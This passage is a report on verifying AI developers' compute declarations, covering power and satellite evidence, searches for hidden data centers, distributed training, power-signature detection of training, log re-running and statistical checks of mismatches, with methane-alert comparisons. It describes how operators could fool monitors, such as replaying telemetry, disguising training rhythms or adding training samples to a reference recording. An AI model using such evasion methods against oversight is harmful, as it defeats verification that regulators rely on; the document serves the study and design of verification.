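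In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a rating scheme for individual data centers above 500 kW, with the first labels in 2027 (The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026)). The labels would make some information about particular sites public, but the numbers behind them might not be audited. The law firm Linklaters says in *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* that auditing is only a possibility for a review due by the end of 2028.

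The United States has less data on how much electricity data centers use. Utilities report to the federal Energy Information Administration each year how much electricity they sell to homes, businesses and industry, but these totals do not identify individual data centers. In early 2024 the agency ordered cryptocurrency miners, whose sites are also large buildings full of computers, to report their electricity use. A mining company and a trade group sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

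Local utilities can provide more useful evidence. In May 2025, Memphis Light, Gas and Water announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW at Colossus 1 and had asked for another 150 MW. The utility's figure is better evidence than xAI's own because the utility runs the grid connection and has no obvious reason to misstate its size. But the figure excludes power generated on site. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, estimates that the 12 turbines left at Colossus 1 can produce about 198 MW on top of the 300 MW from the grid. A reviewer who looked only at the grid connection would have missed about two-fifths of the supply, and would also need the site's gas bills to detect it.

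A supply of 500 MW does not mean that the computers use 500 MW. Some of it runs the cooling, and some may be a reserve. According to Epoch AI, AI data centers typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance. Meter readings would give the actual load, and if they covered the computers separately, a reviewer could use them to limit the possible computing:

maximum chip-hours = electricity used by computers ÷ electricity per chip-hour

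For example, if a site's computers used 100 million kWh in a year and each busy chip accounted for 2 kW, the site could have provided at most 50 million chip-hours at full power. An operator that declared 20 million chip-hours would have to explain what used the rest of the electricity. The explanation might be innocent, since idle chips also draw power.

### Capacity and load do not reveal purpose

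Images and power data show how much computing a site could do, or roughly how heavily it was used, but not what the chips calculated or for whom. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI business all use Colossus 2, and the building looks the same from above whoever is using it. Contracts that divide a site between customers are often secret.

An annual electricity figure also cannot rule out a particular training run. DeepSeek-V3's main training run would have used about 3.2 million kWh, assuming about 1.2 kW per chip, including the chip's share of the server and network. The computers in the median data center in the EU's scheme use more than that in a year. A detailed enough record of power use over time might help distinguish training from answering users' questions, but that requires measurements from much closer to the chips.

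In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because analysts can hardly tell from them how many chips a data center has, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replied that the images could still verify construction and give broad estimates of capacity. Later cases support the Federation on power, which Epoch AI can usually estimate to within a factor of 1.4, but they support Heim and Pilz on chips. At Horinger, Epoch AI had to infer both the chip model and how full the racks were, and its estimate of compute could be wrong by a factor of two.

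## Searching for computing that nobody declared

A reviewer checking a declared data center knows where to look, but showing that a country has declared everything also requires ruling out hidden chips in every other building. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calls the first task correctness and the second completeness. Atmospheric scientists could test completeness for CFC-11 because gas from unknown factories mixed into the air they were sampling. Computing releases nothing comparable, so a searcher has to find either the building or evidence of its chips.

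### How the signs fade as sites shrink

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an international AI agreement into three problems: keeping monitored sites within the rules, ensuring that new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. Most of the proposals they compared concentrate on monitored sites. Monitoring sites and tracking new chips cost more as the limit on computing falls, but both can still work because inspectors deal with each chip individually. Searching for hidden sites is impractical when the sites are below a certain size. If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search only once, when the agreement began.

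The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the time each site would need to reach the EU's threshold at 40% of peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | Difficult to conceal, though not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1 month | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10 months | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
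| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a building that small is suspicious. A site with 100 H100-equivalents needs only a packaged air-conditioning unit, which 43% of all US commercial buildings have.

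Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, but that smaller sites are much harder to find. If the owner is hiding it, even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go undetected. Intelligence agencies may do better, but public sources don't show by how much.

### Four misses

The 10,000 figure rests largely on one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that picks out data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). One of the two smallest was a university cluster.

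Four misses are weak evidence about small sites. A classifier that could find half of such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range, or the classifier might get worse gradually as sites get smaller.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites were in the sample, which makes the perfect score hard to interpret. If there were ten, the true detection rate could be as low as 74% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), and if there were 100, the lower end would be 97%. They don't give a false-alarm rate either. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so a program that wrongly flagged 1% of them would have about 59,000 false alarms to check.

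The test therefore supports the modest claim that software can recognize some ordinary data centers of 10 MW or more from above. As Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, it does not show that smaller ones are undetectable. It also provides no evidence about sites that someone has tried to hide.

### Electricity records

Electricity use might reveal smaller sites than cooling equipment does. Koopmanschap and Barten are doubtful, because a steady load of 10 MW could belong to a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine, and a load of 100 kW could belong to any of a great many businesses. Parshall is more optimistic, mainly because the load is so steady. A typical business closes at night and averages about half its peak demand, while chips in a training run operate around the clock.

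Parshall looked for similarly steady loads among US buildings that average more than 50 kW. In a set of real meter readings, 6 of 796 buildings qualified, but in a computer model of the national building stock, only about 8 of 492,000 did. At the metered rate, inspectors would have about 3,700 buildings to visit nationwide. The meter readings do not come from a representative sample, but the model may make buildings look more regular than they are, so the higher number is safer to plan for. It is still manageable, since the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, conducts about 30,000 inspections a year.

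Utilities have found loads of this size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 million kWh a year. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 sites were operating at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kW, roughly as much as 16 H100s with their cooling. The utility, BC Hydro, looked for gaps between the electricity entering parts of its network and the readings further down, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%. A data center that pays its bills would not create such a gap, so an analyst would have to recognize it from its pattern of use.

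A few chips that share a meter with a large factory will not stand out in the meter's readings. Parshall calculates how many random inspections would give a 95% chance of finding at least one site with such hidden chips within two years, because a secret run that took longer would probably fall behind newer hardware and methods. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 US sites use enough electricity to mask 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's proposed agreement would leave unregistered.

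| Size of the secret run | Sites of 16 H100s needed | Random inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |

Larger runs are easier to find because they need more sites, and an inspector needs to find only one. Under less favorable assumptions about which buildings hold the chips, finding a 10^25 FLOP run would take about 40,000 inspections a year, more than OSHA conducts in total.

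These numbers also depend on the assumptions that an inspector never overlooks chips that are present, that nobody has falsified the grid data, and that the site takes its power from the grid. An American regulator could probably trust data from American utilities, but a foreign government checking a treaty would have to rely on utilities that the other side may control.

### Records, witnesses and inspections on request

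Building permits, sales records and company documents can lead to a site that no image has revealed, but small sites leave fewer such records. People who work at a site can also report it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that a large secret run spread across small clusters would need tens of thousands of clusters, with technicians visiting each one, and that nobody could guarantee that all those people would stay silent. This argument is strong for a frontier-scale run but much weaker for a small one. Parshall estimates that a cluster of 16 chips needs about one hands-on repair a year, so one or two technicians could look after the 131 sites in the table.

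Under MIRI's proposal, the United States and China could also demand inspections, at random or at sites they suspected. An inspection can show whether a particular building contains chips, but inspectors first need the address, which usually comes from a whistleblower, an intelligence agency or an unusual electricity bill.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine how to combine such sources. They list six "layers" of verification: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, and that several together would cover each other's weak points. They treat satellite images only as a supplement.

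The technical layers still need years of work, and an outside device can monitor only the chips it is attached to. The three layers that depend on people are the most readily available for undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programs are nearly ready to use, but that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

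Combining sources helps most when they fail for different reasons. If images, electricity records and whistleblowers each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a site, only one site in eight would escape all three. But a small site has less cooling equipment, a lower electricity bill and fewer employees, so all three are likely to miss it. Baker and colleagues limit their conclusions to operations that use thousands of advanced chips for months, where this problem is less severe.

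One scheme that Harack and colleagues describe for verifying compliance with data center rules would install special hardware in the buildings and build a shared facility, trusted by both sides, to analyze the results without exposing secrets. Both parts would help inspectors check known data centers, but inspectors would still need another way to find unknown ones.

### Training spread over many sites

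A hidden training run could be spread across several buildings. In distributed training, each site typically trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others only occasionally, so the sites can use slower connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centers from communities that train models over the internet.

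Linking large data centers does little to hide them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10 GW training run spread across a dozen sites, and each site would still average more than 800 MW. Training over the internet is a greater worry for inspectors, but those runs have so far been much smaller. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for the leading models. The compute used in internet training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models.

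Two projects reported larger or more open runs in 2026. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who needed no permission to join. Training used substantially more compute than earlier runs of this kind, and the model performed competitively with some models trained in data centers. Pluralis Research's *Agora* (2026) reports a run in which 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. By the simple formula, that is 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/400 of the EU's threshold. The run was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in one place.

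Adding sites also makes training less effective. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If that trend continued up to 10,000 sites, which nobody has tested, a run would need six times as much compute as a centralized one.

Epoch AI expects training over the internet to remain behind the frontier this decade, mainly because its organizers will struggle to gather enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, could at its peak have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. But this obstacle applies to volunteer projects, and a government or a rich company could use chips it already owned. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. The distributed runs so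 far are too small to show whether that will happen.

MIRI has already changed its proposed agreement in response. The original draft required registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The new version also covers clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Because each site normally has to hold a whole copy of the model, the memory limit restricts the size of the models that unregistered sites can train. MIRI estimates that this limit would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites, which would give inspectors more chances to find one. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger runs.

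### What the missing chips could do

However an owner arranges hidden chips, their number cannot exceed the number that nobody has accounted for:

chips in the largest hidden site ≤ chips made − chips accounted for

This is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than trying to detect secret data centers. The limit applies whether the computing is in one building or spread across a thousand linked ones.

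Koopmanschap and Barten calculate a rough worldwide limit on undeclared computing. Of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI had not traced 4.5 million to particular companies. They think much of this is also traceable, which would leave about a million. A single site with a million H100-equivalents would draw about a gigawatt, as much as the largest known AI data centers, so satellites would have found nearly any site that this limit rules out. Ruling out a hidden site of 100,000 would require accounting for 99.5% of the world's chips, and ruling out one of 10,000 would require accounting for 99.95%.

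Even the million may be too low, because a production estimate that is 5% short would leave another million chips uncounted. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is, so a company with well-documented purchases could still keep chips in an undeclared building.

The calculation is more useful for a small country with good records. Suppose manufacturers delivered 50,000 H100s to such a country, inspectors have counted 46,000, and owners can prove that they scrapped 1,000. That leaves 3,000 chips missing, or as many as 3,500 if the delivery records could be wrong by 1%. Those 3,500 chips would draw about 3.5 MW, so satellites could easily miss them. At 40% of peak speed, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in under three months. Reaching 10^26 would take more than two years, or just over one year at 8-bit precision. The country could therefore show that its missing chips had not completed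 a run of 10^26 FLOP in the past year, but not that they had stayed below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

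## Checking what the chips were used for

Burning a tonne of coal has one main effect on the climate, so an emissions compiler who knows the tonnage needs little else to estimate the emissions. A correct chip count is much less informative about how the chips were used. Larkfield, the imaginary British developer, declared 68 × 10^24 FLOP of work, about 8 × 10^24 FLOP less than its 6,000 H100s could have done in the year. Inspectors could count every chip and still not know whether the chips were idle for the undeclared 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or whether some of the declared customer work was a secret training run.

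An inspector has to check that the declared work really happened and that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate problems. Each of their six verification layers could help with both, but the layers are at very different stages of development.

| Approach | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which code, model and data a chip ran | Limited versions exist, but attackers have broken similar features |
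| Network taps | What data moved between chips or left the building | Designs |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether chips were training, and roughly how hard they worked | Tests on single chips and simulated data centers |
| Whistleblower programs | Violations that staff know about | Nearly ready, with unclear reliability |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other or the report | Familiar from other treaties, with unclear reliability |
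| National intelligence | Whatever an agency can find | In use, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

### Recognizing training from its power use

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, exchange results and start again, about once a second. Power use rises and falls with this cycle. Chips that answer users' questions don't follow a regular cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

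Nvidia's chips already report their power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine such readings, taken once a second, to recognize training. The method was about 98% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 43% against the best disguise. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so a cheating operator could replay readings recorded during permitted work.

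An inspector can avoid that problem by using their own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their software distinguished between training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

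The researchers then tried to disguise training in four ways, which slowed it by 28–69%. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time after learning from examples of the others. The fourth, which mixed ordinary inference with small updates to a model add-on, was caught only 48–88% of the time. Detection rose to at least 98% when the researchers added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update.

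Someone cheating could still use a disguise that nobody has tested. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) therefore gave the software only examples of declared work and had it flag anything else. On one H200, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

This method depends on a reference recording that contains only declared work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold from 340 five-second samples of it. Adding 18 samples of training, a minute and a half in all, made the monitor completely miss one kind of hidden training. The added samples caused no extra false alarms that might have alerted the inspector. The tests also used a tiny model, with 168 million parameters.

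Putting a sensor on every chip would be a large job at a site with 100,000 of them. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether one power meter could monitor a whole building. In simulations, the meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. An operator could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute periods by varying the amount of work in each cycle, but over a full day the meter detected at least 87% of these disguised runs. In small training experiments, the disguise required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. The study had no measurements from a real data center, and the meter also detects any other load with a rhythm like training's.

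Measuring how much computing took place is harder. On an Nvidia A100, the energy per operation varied about twofold even at the same numerical precision, mostly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. An operator could do its declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for something else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that, in the worst case, a perfect power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity at the declared precision. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work could use a faster number format.

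Restricting the operator and re-running the declared work reduced the figure to 5.9%. If H100s behave like A100s, 5.9% of Larkfield's capacity for a year would be about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, still just above the EU's threshold. A power meter is therefore much better at detecting training than at proving that a developer stayed below a limit.

### Re-running a sample of the log

An inspector can check declared training directly by repeating some of it. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and records the data used between them. The inspector loads one checkpoint, repeats the next few steps and compares the result with the developer's saved copy. The two should match closely over so few steps. Repeating the whole run from a new random start would prove little, because it would produce a different model even if the developer had been honest.

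The formula for spot-checking a chip register also applies here. If a share f of the logged work is false, an inspector who re-runs n random pieces will catch at least one false piece with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 8 × 10^24 FLOP of Larkfield's supposed customer work was really a training run, about 12% of its log would be false, and checking 24 pieces would give the inspector a 95% chance of exposing it. For the same chance, the inspector would need 29 pieces if 10% of the log was false, but about 3,000 if only 0.1% was. A secret run of a given size is therefore harder to detect at a larger company. For a company that kept a million H100s busy all year, a secret run of 10^25 FLOP would be less than 0.1% of the log, and the inspector would need about 3,800 pieces.

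Above all, the formula assumes that the log is complete. If Larkfield used the missing 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a secret run and never logged it, every piece in the log could be genuine, and re-running them all would find nothing. The formula also assumes that the developer submits the log before learning which pieces the inspector will choose, that the pieces represent equal amounts of computing, and that re-running a false piece always exposes it. If re-running exposes a false piece only half the time, the inspector needs 59 pieces instead of 29 when 10% of the log is false.

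Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested this arithmetic on small neural networks. They faked runs by stopping early and inventing the rest of the record, then re-ran ten pieces of each.

| Share of the run faked | Fakes that should pass, by the formula | Fakes that did pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | None |

The formula worked about as well as one could expect from 45 runs of each kind. One fake passed because the inspector drew a piece that was mostly genuine. Purely statistical checks on the training records were little better than chance at spotting the fakes, since the invented parts imitated real ones. But the networks had at most about 500,000 parameters, less than a millionth as many as DeepSeek-V3. Nguyen and colleagues also did not test records forged to survive re-running, which earlier research found can take less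 computation to produce than honest training.

To guard against such forgeries, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the developer to start training from random numbers and to use a random data order that it did not choose. They also suggest that the inspector check whether each checkpoint has memorized the data just used to train it. A random order is impossible in some reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own data during training. Developers now use more of their compute for reinforcement learning, so it needs its own check.

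Re-running a sample takes relatively little computing, even for a large run. A minute of work on 100,000 chips would take at least 100 minutes on 1,000 similar chips, so 29 such pieces would take about two days. Finding somewhere to do it is harder, because the developer won't hand over its model and data, and the inspector can't trust results from the developer's machines. They would need a small computing cluster that both could secure, which Baker and colleagues say still has to be built.

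Inspectors can also re-run the model on users' prompts to check its logged answers. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method in which the provider and the inspector use the same random seed, so a trusted copy of the model should choose nearly the same words. Within 300 tokens of output, the method reliably detected a model compressed to 4-bit numbers. A provider that logged made-up answers, or answers from a different model, would probably fail this check too.

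### Finding work that nobody logged

An inspector can look for unlogged work by subtraction:

unexplained chip-hours = total chip-hours − declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilization)

Larkfield's chips were available for 52.6 million chip-hours. At 40% utilization, its declared work needed 47.2 million, leaving 5.3 million. But if its engineers achieved 45%, the same work needed only 42 million. The remaining 10.6 million chip-hours could have provided 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the original gap. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend assuming a high utilization. A cheat could also pad the log by declaring the same job twice or adding pointless calculations that it never ran, so the inspector has to check for both.

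Network taps could provide another record of what the chips did. Tapping every connection between individual chips would require changes to some of the most advanced hardware in the data center. Tapping connections between servers is easier, but each tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the taps could store only a sample of the traffic.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the cables that connect the data center to the outside world. A device would compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that passed through them. The inspector would keep the hashes and could later demand the data behind any of them. By the sampling formula, 3,200 demands would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreported 0.1% of the records. The device would make it hard to get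 a secretly trained model out of the building, but it would not stop the training itself. It is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests limiting the connections between chips instead of reading the data sent over them, so inspectors would not need to see any code. A group of perhaps 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry text to users, but it would be too slow for the group to contribute efficiently to a larger training run, at least until distributed training improves.

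Chips that signed a certificate for every job they ran would provide the most complete record, but similar security features have a poor history. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in related Intel and AMD technologies. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after sale, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judges that cryptographic proof of training still needs research and development. It found no prototype of a system that requires several parties to approve a training run before the chips will start it.

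### Inspectors and staff

Inspectors could start work before most of this technology is ready. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the original version of MIRI's proposal, would initially give them continuous physical access to chips. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, which may use too little computing for any meter to detect, so the proposal relies on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance with that restriction.

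Staff can also explain what a job was for. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini names 1,254, so many people would have to keep quiet to sustain a false account of a leading model. Staff can contradict a false declaration only if they know what their employer declared, so Baker and colleagues suggest showing them some of the declarations in confidence. This check will weaken if developers automate more of their research and fewer people know what is happening.

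### Three claims put to the test

In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute over four years to research on controlling superintelligent AI, but it dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had not kept the promise and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

A log of which team ran each job, checked by re-running a sample, could have shown how many chip-hours the alignment team received. Checking that number against OpenAI's commitment would also have required a schedule and a definition of which work counted. Suppose OpenAI had secured 50,000 chips. A fifth of their time over four years would be about 350 million chip-hours, or 73 million in the first ten months at an even pace. If the log showed 10 million, OpenAI could still have answered that it planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, or counted safety work by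 other teams. Re-running a job shows what the chips calculated, but whether it was alignment research depends on the definition, and some training makes a model both safer and more useful.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different kind of commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), under which a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. To show when the wait began, the developer could give an outside body a hash of the finished model, which would prove that the model existed by the time the body received the hash.

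It is much harder to check that nobody used the model for research during the wait. Safety testers have to run it, and a power meter cannot distinguish their requests from an engineer's request for training code. A hundred chips could serve many engineers but would be only 0.1% of capacity at a site with 100,000 chips, far too small a share for power readings to detect. The inspector would need a log of every request and who made it. This log might be nearly complete if the model existed in only one data center and all traffic passed through a monitored gateway. Yet if 50 of 10 million requests broke the rule, an inspector would have to sample about 600,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one, so software would have to search them all. The log also would not show whether an engineer had borrowed an idea from a tester's report.

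A 90-day ban on starting any large training run would be easier to check, because a building's power meter might detect a violation within a day if the simulated results hold up in practice. But it would also block training runs done without the stronger model's help, which Amodei's waiting period would allow.

No physical record could settle a lab's claim that AI has doubled the pace of its research, because the claim depends on how fast the research would have gone without AI. Records could show how much code AI wrote and how many chips ran AI research assistants. If a third of a lab's chips ran such assistants, there would be reason to question a claim that AI hardly helped. But AI could write nearly all the code without doubling the pace of research if scientists still had to wait for their experiments to finish.

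Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI would give better evidence. The evaluation group METR did this with 16 experienced programmers in early 2025. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but researchers' impressions of their own speed may be no more reliable than the programmers' were. Outside evaluators with employee-like access, which METR staff now have at Anthropic, could run a similar trial inside a lab.

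## Deciding whether a mismatch is real and getting an answer

Chip records, satellite images and power meters all have errors, so even an honest developer's report will often differ from an outside estimate. A reviewer needs a way to tell these differences from false declarations, and needs the developer to answer questions.

### From a gap to a question

Suppose a developer called Northgate declares that it had 100,000 H100-equivalents at its only site on 31 March. An outside tracker estimates 210,000 from a satellite image taken in May. The reviewer then takes six steps.

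1. Align the dates. Northgate opened a new hall in April with room for 40,000 H100-equivalents, so the comparable estimate for March is 170,000. Dates matter a great deal for AI sites: IT power at Colossus 2 doubled between January and April 2026.
2. Align the boundaries. Another company keeps 20,000 of its own H100-equivalents in the building, which leaves 150,000.
3. Convert the units. Both figures have to use the same numerical precision and the same rule for counting double chips like the GB200. Here they do, so nothing changes.
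4. Compare the remaining gap with the uncertainties.
5. Look for a source of error that the two figures share.
6. Ask Northgate to explain, then revise the declaration, the estimate or both.

More than half of the original gap disappears in the first two steps, before anyone has to suspect Northgate of anything. For the fourth step there is a simple test:

z = difference between the two figures ÷ √(σ_1² + σ_2²)

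σ_1 and σ_2 are the standard deviations of the two figures, and σ² is called the variance. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, two correct methods will give a z above 1.96 only 5% of the time.

The tracker's error is a ratio. If its estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, the range runs from 107,000 to 210,000, which is 43,000 below the estimate but 60,000 above it. Taking logarithms turns ratios into differences and makes the range symmetrical. Since 80% of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle,

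σ = ln(1.4) ÷ 1.28 = 0.263

Northgate counted its chips, so its own standard deviation might be 1%, or 0.01. Then

z = ln(150,000 ÷ 100,000) ÷ √(0.263² + 0.01²) = 0.405 ÷ 0.263 = 1.54

If Northgate's declaration is correct, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 12% of the time. The outside estimate would have to exceed about 167,000 for the gap to meet the usual 5% standard.

The probability that Northgate is cheating depends partly on how common cheating is, so the 12% does not make it 88%. If 1,000 developers report and 50 of them hide a third of their chips, about half of the 50, or 25, would have an outside estimate at least 1.5 times their declaration. So would about 6% of the 950 honest developers, or 58. Most of the developers with a gap like Northgate's would therefore be honest.

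The calculation also overstates the tracker's accuracy, because Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 applies to power, not chips. Epoch AI's range for Huawei's Horinger site implies a σ of about 0.4, which would reduce Northgate's z to about 1. An honest developer would see a gap that large about a third of the time.

Bigger exaggerations are easy to reject. Musk claimed a gigawatt at Colossus 2, where 350 MW of cooling was visible. Comparing the two figures gives a z-score of about 3, even if the gigawatt included cooling and other building loads.

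A reviewer can also combine results from several sites. If a company had ten sites and the outside estimate averaged 1.5 times the declaration, z would rise to 4.9, provided the ten errors were independent. If half of the variance came from a flaw in the cooling model used for all ten estimates, z would be only about 2.1. A reviewer who tests many sites separately should expect false alarms. If the declarations for all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database were honest, about five sites would still fail at the 5% level.

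### Two figures from one company statement

Agreement can be misleading too. Suppose Northgate has 150,000 H100-equivalents but announces 100,000. A tracker without a sharp image of the site uses the announced number. A newspaper quotes the tracker, and a bank's analyst quotes the newspaper. The reviewer then has three outside sources that match the declaration, and all three are 50,000 too low. Methane inversions have the same problem where satellite data are sparse, because the supposedly independent estimate then relies mostly on the official inventory.

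The test assumes independent errors, so a z near zero proves nothing when the outside estimate relies on the company's own data. The reviewer has to find out who first published each input and recalculate the outside estimate without any that came from the company. For Colossus 2 in June 2026, that means comparing SpaceX's 946 MW with the 850 MW that Epoch AI calculated from the cooling equipment. The resulting z is 0.4, so the cooling estimate supports SpaceX's figure, although it would also have supported 700 MW.

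When the reviewer finally asks Northgate about the mismatch, the question should be one it can answer with evidence. Northgate might say that a third of its racks are empty, which satellite images cannot show. The reviewer could then ask for the March electricity readings, since 150,000 busy H100-equivalents would draw about 50% more power than 100,000 would. If the readings fit the declaration, the tracker should lower its estimate.

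Sometimes the reporting company has to correct its own figure. The operator of Hail Creek, an Australian coal mine, had estimated its methane with a statewide emission factor. Aircraft measurements gave three to eight times as much, according to the UN Environment Programme's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025). The researchers had only five days of flights over two years, so the operator could have dismissed the result as a few days of unusually high emissions, but in 2025 it revised its reported emissions upward.

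### What happens when nobody has to answer

Most methane alerts get no such response. Since 2023, UNEP has run the Methane Alert and Response System, which searches data from more than 30 satellite instruments for large plumes. UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) describes how software flags likely plumes and an analyst checks each one before an alert goes out. The alert goes to an official nominated by the government, and sometimes to the company as well, but neither has to respond.

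The table combines figures from the 2025 report, a UNEP press release (2026), and Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026).

| Date | Alerts sent so far | Share answered | Fixes confirmed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | – | 1% | 6 |
| September 2025 | More than 3,500 | 12% | 25 |
| June 2026 | More than 5,000 | 13% | More than 40 |
| November 2026 | – | – | 46 |

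An alert counts as answered if someone investigates and reports back to UNEP, even if the leak continues. For some of the fixes, UNEP only verified the result. Some fixes were easy, such as one in Libya, where the operator relit a gas flare that wind had blown out.

UNEP credits the rise in the response rate from 1% to 12% partly to closer contact with governments. Some of the rise may come from a change in counting. UNEP used to send an alert for each plume, but in 2025 it began grouping plumes by source. New Energy World's *More tools launched to get a grip on methane emissions* (2026) reports that UNEP now divides the number of sources with an answer by the number with an alert over 12 months. If an operator answers once about a leak seen ten times, its response rate is now 100%, where the old method would have given 10%.

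Response rates differ widely between countries, and technical capacity explains only part of the difference. Yemen's national oil company has no methane detectors, yet it investigates every alert and has shut down fields when repairs failed. The United States answered 2% of its alerts, according to *Big Oil's Big Methane is Still a Big Problem*, an article by the campaign group Earthworks that cites UNEP. A country's response rate is also a poor guide to how many repairs it makes. Turkmenistan answered only about 20% of its alerts in 2025 but shares the record for successful fixes, with eight (Progres.Online's *Limited Response to Methane Emissions Notifications in Turkmenistan*).

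An answer may also be wrong. In the Argentine province of Neuquén, officials visited a site after an alert and found that the operator had released unburned gas, contrary to what it had first told them.

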